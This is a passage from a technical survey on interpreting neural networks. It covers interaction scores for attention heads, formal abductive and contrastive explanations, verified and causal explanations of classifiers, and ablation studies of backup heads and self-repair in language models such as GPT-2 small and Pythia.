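Even a correctly measured interaction can be hard to interpret. The heads that detect the repeated name and the negative name movers all have positive INTs. Yet all 36 pairings of the detecting heads with S-inhibition heads have negative cross-interactions, as in an AND gate, because each head is less useful without the other. The eight pairings of S-inhibition heads with negative name movers have positive cross-interactions because the negative name movers do less harm without the S-inhibition heads, not because the heads can replace each other. For example, ablating L8H6 halves the harm that L10H7 does, from 1.25 logits to 0.62.

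Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, object to representing an interaction with one signed number. Their proof uses an output that is 1 when an odd number of three random binary inputs are 1. Changing any one input always changes the output, but someone who knows only two of the inputs can do no better than guess. Some standard indices give every pair a score of zero, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of plus or minus 1/4. Aghilar and colleagues don't claim that every network has this problem.

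They instead measure a component's effect under every combination of ablations of the other components and report three numbers. Its unique contribution is the smallest effect. Redundancy is how far the ordinary single-ablation effect exceeds the smallest, and synergy is how far the largest exceeds the ordinary one. They tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the indirect-object circuit. L9H9 had an ordinary effect of −0.05, which looks negligible, but a redundancy of 0.22 and a synergy of 0.59. The smallest and largest effects can come from combinations of ablations that resemble nothing in the network's normal operation, which is also a problem with searching for any witness that works.

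The size of an interaction also depends on how the output is measured. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the margin, and the threshold for the right answer is 1. Measured by the margin, each head has an NIE and a PIE of 2 and no interaction. Measured by whether the answer is right, each has an NIE of 0, a PIE of 1 and an interaction of −1. Geneticists face the same difficulty. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* shows that any non-linear rescaling of an additive trait creates interactions between genes and environment. An interaction survives every order-preserving rescaling if a gene raises the trait in one environment and lowers it in another. On a single prompt, a head whose effect changes sign in this way would be the safest kind of interaction to report. On average, the backup head L11H2 lowers the margin by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24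 once the name movers are removed.

### Redundancy without a culprit

Suppose a later layer reads head Z whenever Z carries a name, and reads head Q only when Z is blank. Both heads carry "Mary" on the clean prompt and are blank on the corrupted one. On the clean prompt, the layer takes "Mary" from Z and ignores Q, just as Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. But the answer is "Mary" if either head carries it, so Z and Q each get the same scores as an input to an OR gate, with an NIE of 0, a PIE of 1 and an interaction of −1. Their cross-interaction is +1. All these scores would be the same if the layer used both signals equally.

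More ablations of Z and Q wouldn't help, because the two networks give the same answer for every combination of the heads. The difference shows up only in the signal that the layer receives. A researcher could measure that signal as a separate outcome, and would find that it depends on Z but not on Q. To conclude that Z caused the answer and Q didn't, the researcher still needs a rule about what counts as a cause.

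The scores work better when a backup stays off. If Q switches on only when Z is blank and the prompt contains "Mary", it is off in both the clean and the corrupted runs. Patching Q then changes nothing, so all its scores are zero, while Z's are unchanged. The PIE therefore favours Z, which matches the usual verdict on early preemption. But this result depends on Q's value happening to be the same in both runs, since the PIE does not test which head supplied the answer.

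How much this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to prune the network needs to know that removing either head is safe but removing both is not, and the interaction provides that information. But someone asking why the model said "Mary" on this occasion wants to know that the name came from Z.

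## The formal-logic view: minimal reasons in the input

Ablation and patching compare a network's actual run with a few alternatives, while researchers in formal explainability try to prove claims about every alternative input. They look for features of the input, such as pixels or the entries on a loan application, that guarantee a single decision by a classifier. Most of this work treats the network as a single function from inputs to decisions, so it can't identify which head supplied an answer. But people who ask for a cause may want to know which features were enough for the decision, or which would have to change to reverse it, and this work defines both exactly.

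### Two kinds of explanation

Let f be the classifier and x the actual input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define the two kinds as follows:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set S of features such that f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set T of features such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some input x′ that agrees with x outside T.

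"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do. Another explanation of the same decision may still contain fewer features.

A majority classifier with three binary features outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. When the input is 1,1,1, fixing any two features guarantees the output, whatever the third is. Fixing only one doesn't, because the other two could both be 0. The abductive explanations are therefore the three pairs of features. Changing one feature leaves two 1s and the same output, while changing any two reverses it, so the contrastive explanations are the same three pairs.

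Abductive and contrastive explanations usually differ. On the input 1,1,0, the only abductive explanation is the first two features together, and each of those features is a contrastive explanation by itself.

Several groups arrived at the first definition under different names. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) traces it to Shih, Choi and Darwiche's 2018 work on "prime implicant" explanations, to Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva in 2019, and to Darwiche and Hirth in 2020, who used the term "sufficient reasons".

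### Why each family determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

To see why, suppose that a set S does not guarantee the decision. Then some input agrees with x on S but gets a different decision. The features on which it differs from x form a set that can change the decision and shares no features with S. Conversely, if some set that can change the decision shares no features with S, we can change the decision while keeping S fixed, so S does not guarantee it. A set therefore guarantees the decision exactly when it shares a feature with every set that can change it. We need to check only the minimal sets that can change it, because every larger one contains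 a minimal one. These minimal sets are the contrastive explanations, so the minimal sets that guarantee the decision are their minimal hitting sets.

The other half follows in the same way. Changing the features in a set T can change the decision exactly when the features outside T don't guarantee it. This happens when every abductive explanation includes at least one feature in T.

Ignatiev and colleagues derived the theorem from a result that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. The theorem can also be used to find mistakes, including one in their own running example. A classifier predicts that a user will skip long texts, and will read short ones if the thread is new or the author is known. Given a short text in a new thread by a known author, it predicts "read". Ignatiev and colleagues say that length and thread form the only abductive explanation. But changing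 both the thread and the author would reverse the prediction, while changing only one would not, so these two features form a contrastive explanation. By the theorem, the author must therefore appear in some abductive explanation. Length and author form one, because the classifier predicts "read" for any short text by a known author, whether or not the thread is new.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), collecting contrastive examples and finding their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for the smallest abductive explanation.

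### Verified explanations of larger networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the basic way to compute an abductive explanation of a neural network. The method starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a program called a verifier tries to prove that no permitted change to the free features alters the decision. If it succeeds, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the feature is fixed again as part of the explanation. For images, researchers usually permit each pixel to change only by a limited amount.

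The basic method tests each feature while keeping the previously freed features free. Testing each feature separately and then freeing all those that passed would be a mistake because, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*, two features can each be irrelevant alone and critical together. Redundant heads cause the same problem for single ablations.

Verification is slow, and until recently these methods worked only on networks with tens of activations or few inputs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) extended them to networks with about 230,000 activations. Boumazouza and colleagues produced the first explanations of this kind for a small residual network, ResNet-2B, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. The table shows how many pixels the explanations contain.

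| Images | Method | Largest change to a pixel, as a share of its range | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | De Palma and colleagues, standard | 25% | 452 of 784 | 4.0 hours |
| Handwritten digits | De Palma and colleagues, new definition | 25% | 457 of 784 | 1.2 hours |
| Small photographs | De Palma and colleagues, standard | 6.3% | 731 of 1,024 | 7.1 hours |
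| Small photographs | De Palma and colleagues, new definition | 6.3% | 733 of 1,024 | 1.8 hours |
| Small photographs | Boumazouza and colleagues | 0.8% | 548 of 1,024 | 0.5 hours |

The times don't show which method is faster, because the networks and hardware differ and the first four rows average over only three images each. But in every row, the explanation covers more than half the image.

In the standard runs, the verifier never found a change that altered the decision. Every pixel in the explanation was there only because the verifier had run out of time, so some of them may not belong there. De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the pixels into three groups: those the verifier proved safe to free, those for which it found a change that altered the decision, and those it could not settle. They let the unsettled pixels vary in later tests, which makes it easier to find changes that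 alter the decision. On the digits, the verifier found such a change for 207 of the 457 pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues save time by computing linear bounds on how much each pixel could contribute to a different decision, then freeing many pixels at once if their worst-case contributions add up to too little to change the decision. One round freed fewer than 6 pixels per photograph on average, but recomputing the bounds after each round raised the total to 476. The remaining 548 pixels are sufficient for the decision, but the bounds are too loose to show that all of them are needed.

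*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) handles networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. Explaining these networks takes far fewer calls to the verifier, but according to the paper, verification doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

Faster verifiers won't necessarily make explanations short, because a guarantee over many alternatives may need many features. In the prompt about Mary and John, letting the word "store" vary means allowing any of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. If even one of them changes the answer, an explanation that keeps every other word must keep "store" as well. Allowing only names of places would probably shorten the explanation but weaken the guarantee. A researcher who picks a corrupted prompt for activation patching makes a similar choice about which alternatives count.

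### When a contrastive explanation is an actual cause

Under three conditions, the contrastive explanations of a decision are exactly its causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition:

- The causal model contains only the input features and the decision, with no variables for the inside of the network.
- The features are causally independent, so that setting one leaves the others unchanged.
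- Both analyses allow the same alternative values.

Freezing then makes no difference, because any feature we don't change keeps its actual value anyway. A cause is therefore just a minimal set of features whose change reverses the decision. In the majority example, each of the three pairs is a joint cause of the output.

The first condition excludes most of what makes preemption difficult. Suppose a model of late preemption contains only Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the bottle. Each throw is an abductive explanation, since either one guarantees that the bottle shatters, and the only contrastive explanation is both throws together. Symmetric overdetermination has the same explanations. The Halpern–Pearl definition can single out Suzy's throw only when the model also includes the hits.

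### Explaining image classifiers

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, connect sufficiency with actual causation through Halpern's definition of an explanation. Roughly, a set of feature values explains a decision if it meets three requirements across all the contexts under consideration:

- The values guarantee the decision.
- Whenever the values and the decision occur together, at least one of the values is part of an actual cause.
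- No smaller part of the set meets the first two requirements.

They prove that the second requirement holds automatically if the features are causally independent, include everything that directly affects the decision, can occur in any combination, and can produce a different decision. The proof uses the same idea as the duality theorem. A smallest change that reverses the decision must involve a feature in the sufficient set, because otherwise the decision would have stayed the same, and the features it changes are an actual cause. Under these conditions, every abductive explanation is also an explanation in Halpern's sense.

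If features aren't independent, a sufficient feature may not be part of any cause. In one example, A copies B, and C is on if either A or B is on. All three are on. Switching A on guarantees that C is on, but switching A off leaves B on, so C stays on. Switching B off switches off both A and C. B is therefore a cause by itself, and A isn't part of any cause.

The second requirement is only that some feature be *part* of a cause, which matters when there is redundancy. Suppose three people vote for a candidate who needs one vote. Each vote explains the victory under Halpern's definition. Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues had used a stricter version, in which the explanation must contain an entire cause, so the only explanation is all three votes together. Chockler and Halpern reasonably find that too strict. A classifier may recognise a cat from its ears and nose, or from its tail and hind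 paws, and either set of features can explain the label.

Explaining an absence is harder, because brain tumours are so rare that almost any pixel "guarantees" the label "no tumour" with high probability. Chockler and Halpern address this by considering only scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and by requiring a probability very close to 1. A good explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. Existing tools can't produce such an explanation, because they rank pixels by importance and no region of a healthy scan stands out.

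One such tool is ReX, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. It ranks pixels by an approximation of their responsibility. A pixel's responsibility is 1/k if the smallest actual cause containing it has k members. In the majority example, each feature has a responsibility of 1/2. ReX then adds pixels to a blank image in order of rank until the classifier returns the original label.

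*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extended the search to several explanations of one image. Its tool, MULTEX, moves a circular window around the image, looks for places where the visible pixels are enough to produce the label, and trims the unnecessary pixels. On 3,923 ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet50, it found at least two non-overlapping explanations for 92% of the images. When each explanation also had to keep 90% of the classifier's original confidence, it did so for 48%.

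Redundancy thus seems to be normal in the input, and in principle the number of overlapping explanations can be very large. If a classifier tests whether at least half of an image's pixels are green, and all of them are, then any half of the pixels is an explanation. An image with only 20 pixels would have 184,756 explanations.

These explanations averaged about 8% of the image, far less than the verified ones, because MULTEX gives a much weaker guarantee. It tests a patch by replacing the remaining pixels with one masking colour, not with every value they could take. A patch that is enough when everything else is hidden may not be enough when part of the background is visible, since that part could favour a different label. Chockler and colleagues treat the test as equivalent to Halpern's definition over all partial coverings of the image, but this holds only if, once a patch produces the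 label, uncovering more of the image never changes it.

The tool can still find errors. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". A patch of the player's shorts was enough to produce that label, with slightly higher confidence than two patches that showed part of the racket. The classifier has evidently learned to associate tennis clothes with rackets, but this doesn't show that the shorts produced the label when the whole photograph was visible.

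Chockler and Halpern also suggest that pixels may not be independent. In their example, lighting one pixel switches off another, which gives the same equations as Suzy and Billy. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening reply that covering a cat's ear leaves the pixels of its eye unchanged. This is true of edits to an image file, which are the only changes their tool makes. But dependence matters if the question is about the scene in front of the camera, and they accept that it matters for data in tables.

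### Inputs that depend on one another

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, by Jannick Strobel, Muqsit Azeem and Stefan Leue, drops the assumption that inputs are independent. It adds a causal model of the inputs, with true-or-false variables and equations describing how they affect one another. The network receives all the variables and returns a score. Because changing one input can now change others, freezing variables makes a difference again.

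In their example, a bank's network classifies a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Correcting the cash flow isn't enough to change the classification, because the equations then make this applicant's exposure unsecured. If we freeze the exposure at its actual value, the same correction brings the score below the threshold, so negative cash flow is a cause. High expenses are a cause without any freezing.

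If we ignore the equations for a second applicant, the causes are the three pairs drawn from low income, high expenses and unsecured exposure, as in the majority classifier. The abductive explanations are the same three pairs. With the equations, low income is a cause by itself, because raising this applicant's income also lowers the expenses. The two pairs that contain income are then no longer minimal, so the only joint cause left is high expenses together with unsecured exposure.

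An exhaustive search gives every variable one of three roles: it belongs to the candidate cause, it stays frozen, or it follows its equation. With 28 variables there are about 23 trillion combinations. The authors' algorithm, CausEx, considers many combinations at once, using a technique called branch and bound:

1. Take candidate causes in order of size, skipping any that contain a cause already found.
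2. Flip the candidate's values and leave the roles of all other variables undecided.
3. Compute lower and upper bounds on the network's score across every way of deciding those roles.
4. If the bounds show that the outcome always survives, discard the whole group. If they show that it always fails, record the candidate as a cause. Otherwise, split the group by deciding one variable's role and repeat the test on each half.

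Strobel and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every actual cause, along with a smallest witness for each.

They tested it on randomly generated causal models, with a time limit of 180 seconds. It finished every run with up to 28 variables, taking a median of 34.5 seconds at that size. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all did at 34. Brute force handled up to 20 variables. Network size mattered much less. With 10 variables, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden units hardly changed the running time.

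Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. A run had no cause if no permitted change moved the network's score by more than 0.3, the threshold for a different outcome. A tool that returns a single explanation would be incomplete for most of these runs, although random models may not resemble real ones.

The case study concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which provides food assistance in the United States. The aim was to explain why a network trained to predict whether a review of a household's case would find an error flagged particular households. The input has 20 variables, 10 of which follow from the other 10 under federal rules. For example, one variable records whether the household has an elderly or disabled member, and two others record each condition separately.

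The flagged households had 11 distinct profiles. CausEx found a median of 23 causes per profile, and 50 when the variables were treated as independent. Of the 1,118 causes found under independence, only 166 exactly matched a cause from the full model, and 167 (14.9%) were spurious, meaning that the change no longer removed the flag once the variables that depended on it were recomputed.

The 14.9% applies only to this causal model and this network. The model leaves out deductions and state waivers. The network was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for always guessing the more common answer. The full model also returns some unhelpful causes, such as a household's eligibility, which a caseworker can't change directly.

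Whether a cause counts as spurious also depends on the question. The network accepts any combination of its 20 inputs, even an impossible household that has an elderly member but is marked false for "elderly or disabled". Its score for that household falls below the threshold. The change is therefore accurate information about how the network responds to its inputs, but it's a poor answer to a family asking why the network flagged them.

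### Applying the definitions inside a network

Any two networks that compute the same function have the same abductive and contrastive explanations, even if their internal computations differ. CausEx shares this limitation because it models the causes of the inputs in detail but treats the network as a single equation.

However, the definitions don't require the features to be inputs. The heads of a single transformer layer don't affect one another, so we can treat their outputs as the features and the rest of the network as the classifier. If two heads in one layer each add 2 to a margin with a threshold of 1, each head is an abductive explanation of the answer and the pair is the contrastive explanation. This approach fails for heads in different layers, because later heads respond to earlier ones. Explaining the role of a backup head in a later layer would require a causal model like the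 one Strobel and colleagues build for inputs.

Two recent papers use a network's internal neurons but still explain its output by the input, not by the internal components that caused it. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fixes the activations of internal neurons to make the search for input features feasible in deeper networks. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) translates an entire network, whose neurons either fire or do not, into a binary causal model. Its first version took hours to find an explanation.

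Scale is the other obstacle. CausEx handles about 28 true-or-false variables, while GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each of which outputs a vector of real numbers.

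## What ablation experiments found about backup heads and self-repair

When an ablation removes an important component from a trained language model, later components often change what they contribute, which restores part of the lost effect. This recovery is called self-repair. Three studies from 2022 to 2024 reported it, first on one task in one small model and then on ordinary text in several larger ones. More recent work has tried to identify the components responsible.

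### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across backup heads while checking their circuit for the indirect-object task. Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, and they wanted to know whether they had missed any name movers. They therefore mean-ablated all three known name movers at once, which reduced the margin by only 5%.

They then repeated their path-patching measurements on the damaged model. Heads that had raised the margin only slightly before were now its main source. Of the two negative name movers, one lowered the margin less than before, and the other, L10H7, now raised it. Wang and colleagues picked out eight of the heads that now raised the margin and called them backup name movers. These eight belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff Wang and colleagues call arbitrary.

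On normal prompts, four of the eight heads attend to the right name and copy it, much as name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. The other two attend mainly to "John", one to its first occurrence and one to its second. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads did after the ablation, and they may have had no common function before it.

The discovery also exposed a weakness in the usual way of checking a circuit, which is to see whether it reproduces the model's normal margin. A simpler circuit without the backups or the negative name movers did so about as well as the full one. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the resulting margins. The full circuit did well when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the worst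 cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two margins up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original margin. The model probably has spare capacity for this task beyond the eight backups.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

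McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished statements of fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The researchers ablated the whole output of an attention or MLP layer at the final token, rather than single heads, by replacing it with outputs from 15 other prompts.

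"The Hydra Effect" measured each layer's importance to the model's top-ranked token in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the token's logit, found by converting the layer's output straight into logits while holding the final rescaling step fixed. The second was the fall in that logit when the layer was ablated. Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers, so the researchers expected the fall to be larger than the direct contribution. On most prompts and in most layers, it was smaller.

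To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct contribution before and after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLP layers, which pushed the top token's logit down in the normal run, pushed it down less after the ablation.

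An output can stay the same after an ablation for two different reasons. Suppose a layer writes 2 to a logit. In one simplified network, a later layer always writes the negative of whatever the first layer writes, so the total is 0 before and after the first layer is ablated. In another, a later layer writes nothing until the first layer is ablated and then writes 2, so the total is 2 both times. McGrath and colleagues call the first case erasure and the second self-repair, but their measure of compensation includes both, as do most later uses of the word "self-repair".

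Across the full set of prompts, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. Ablating a layer that contributed 3 logits directly would therefore lower the final logit by about 0.9. A layer's direct contribution best predicted how later layers responded at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variation between prompts. But at that depth, almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less, with very little from other attention layers taking over. The 92% is therefore poor evidence for backups of the kind found in the indirect-object task.

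The fit across prompts is still useful evidence about single prompts, because a researcher who knows how much layer 23 contributed to one answer can predict fairly well how much of that contribution later layers would restore. Ablation on one prompt is less reliable, since its effect varied considerably with the replacement activation, and McGrath and colleagues needed several replacements to get a stable figure. They also ask whether the layer that acts in the intact network or the layers that compensate should count as responsible for the output, and suggest using Halpern's work on actual causality to answer this.

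### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and removing an entire layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B and several other models they used a million tokens from The Pile, the dataset on which the Pythia models were trained. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token:

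self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Each head contributes strongly to only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. The repair was imperfect on average, and ablation still caused a small but noticeable drop in performance.

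Individual tokens varied far more than these averages suggest. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for selected heads in Pythia-410M. After a head was removed, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so that the correct token scored higher without it. For L20H14, a head with sizeable contributions, there was no clear relationship between its contribution to a token and the effect of removing it. The average for such a head is almost no help in explaining a particular answer. The measure also tracks the correct next token, so it doesn't explain the model's choice when the model prefers another token.

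Some of the repair involves no component responding at all. Before the network computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If r = S/S′,

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's contribution

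If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and r is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling alone therefore makes up for 0.19 of the missing 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, on average, in many layers. The figure is rough because some of the raw percentages were extreme, so they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. They also describe rescaling as explaining up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if later changes restore 60% of a head's direct contribution, including 30% from rescaling, then rescaling accounts for half the repair.

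The value of r depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, r was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when the researchers ablated the head with activations from other text, and on all of them when they used zeros. For this reason, they advise against zero ablation and suggest freezing the rescaling step.

Another part of the repair comes from a small number of neurons in the final MLP layer, many of which partly cancel a head's signal in the normal run. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution on over 40% of the tokens tested.

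The neurons that contribute most to self-repair change from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M was repaired most and listed the ten neurons that contributed most on each. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens. A researcher explaining one answer therefore has to find the neurons involved on that prompt.

It is still unclear why networks repair damage that doesn't occur in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components and so favours networks that can work without them. Rushing and Nanda suspect that much of the repair is a by-product of something else, as it clearly is with rescaling. Perhaps many heads can do the same job, and each does it only if the residual stream contains signs that the job still needs doing. In support of this, the backup name movers started copying names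 when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But they had the impression that some basic types of head, such as induction heads, aren't repaired.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports redundancy that single ablations miss. In small transformers trained to sort, ablating the components in one group one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating the whole group together lowered it by 43.8 points.

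Gong and colleagues developed a method for finding backups, called conditional co-ablation. The researcher first names a set S of primary heads. The method then measures every other head's effect twice, once with S in place and once with S removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. If z(A) stands for the model's logits after ablating the heads in A, then for a head u:

effect with S in place: d(u) = z(∅) − z(u)

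effect with S removed: d(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u)

score(u) = size of d(u | S) − size of d(u)

The "size" of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. Each token is weighted by its probability in the intact run. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.5, and ablating a head lowers only that token's logit, by 0.2 with the primary heads in place and by 1 without them. The sizes are 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.25, and the head's score is the difference, 0.24. A head whose effect is the same in both cases scores zero, even if it is important.

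The growth in a head's effect combines all its interactions with the primary heads, however many are involved, so testing each combination is unnecessary. Scoring 141 heads takes 284 forward passes per prompt, including one for the intact model.

Their proof that such a second measurement can be necessary uses a very small network. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are removed. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activation of 1, and the output is

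base + w × [q + (1 − q) × b]

With the primary heads present, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating b doesn't change the output. Ablating n doesn't either, because n isn't in the formula. Small changes to b or n also have no effect, so both gradients are zero. With the primary heads ablated, the output is base + w × b, so ablating b removes w, while ablating n still has no effect. No score based on each component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish b from n.

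The proof doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence from the intact model. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name identifies the known backups very well, but only someone who already knows how name movers work would think to rank them this way.

### How well the method finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues started from the three primary name movers in GPT-2 small and used the method to rank the other 141 heads, with 96 prompts and zero ablation. They scored the ranking by its AUC, which is how often a backup head ranks above a non-backup head (0.5 by chance).

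| Ranking | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name in the intact model | 0.96 |
| Growth in direct contribution to the margin | 0.971 |

Despite an AUC of 0.941, the method gives an imprecise short list. Only four of its top eight heads were documented backups, and six of its top twenty. The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight documented backups by removing the same three heads. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set using only attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. It contained five heads, three of them among the original eight, and the method found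 them with an AUC of 0.983.

The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any ablation that does similar damage. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40 on new prompts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block computed and not on the size of the disturbance.

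Rescaling doesn't explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues froze the scaling in the normalisation steps, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, the growth of other heads fell, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

### Whether the backups do the repairing

A head's effect could grow without the head being responsible for much of the recovery. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin, in logits:

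| Heads | Intact model | Primary heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups were already contributing in the intact model, and they supplied slightly less than half of the heads' response. Much of the rest probably came from heads that oppose the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair on this task to the two negative name movers, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such opposition is already present in the normal run.

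The backups' response was gradual. Removing a backup from the intact model caused an average drop of 0.05 logits. The drop grew to 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and three name movers, and it grew just as steadily when they gradually turned down all three.

The freezing test is the most direct evidence that these responses matter. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, fixed eight other heads at their outputs from the intact run so that those heads could not respond, and measured how much further the margin fell.

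| How they chose the eight frozen heads | Documented backups included | Further fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 |
| Best gradient-based score | 0 | 1.36 |
| Similar activity to the name movers | 3 | 1.97 |
| At random | 0.25 on average | 0.27 |

The heads chosen by co-ablation account for part of the repair. But a large fall in the margin when heads are frozen doesn't show that they are backups, because the heads chosen by the gradient-based method included no documented backups and freezing them lowered the margin more. Freezing a head that works against the answer would also lower the margin, because the head's negative effect would stay at full strength.

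Gong and colleagues also added the eight chosen heads to a circuit that lacked the backups, and measured how much the circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the whole model's. The difference fell from 0.47 to 0.24 logits, whereas with random heads it was 0.50. In a stricter test, they removed the name movers and the chosen heads together, then compared the margin on each prompt with the margin after removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two margins differed by 0.99 logits on average, against 1.24 for random heads. This is only a modest improvement on chance, though they call it a close match.

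### Other circuits and models

Wang and colleagues documented the backups for name movers, but nobody has done the same for other circuits, so Gong and colleagues used less direct tests. In GPT-2 small, they removed four kinds of primary head on three sets of prompts each. They then froze the remaining heads one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the repair. The co-ablation score correlated positively with these measurements in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

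They also tested eight models from other families on random sequences of tokens that repeat once. Models predict the second half largely with induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by each method. The table shows the resulting loss as a multiple of the loss when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

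| Model | Co-ablation | Single ablation | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.6 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

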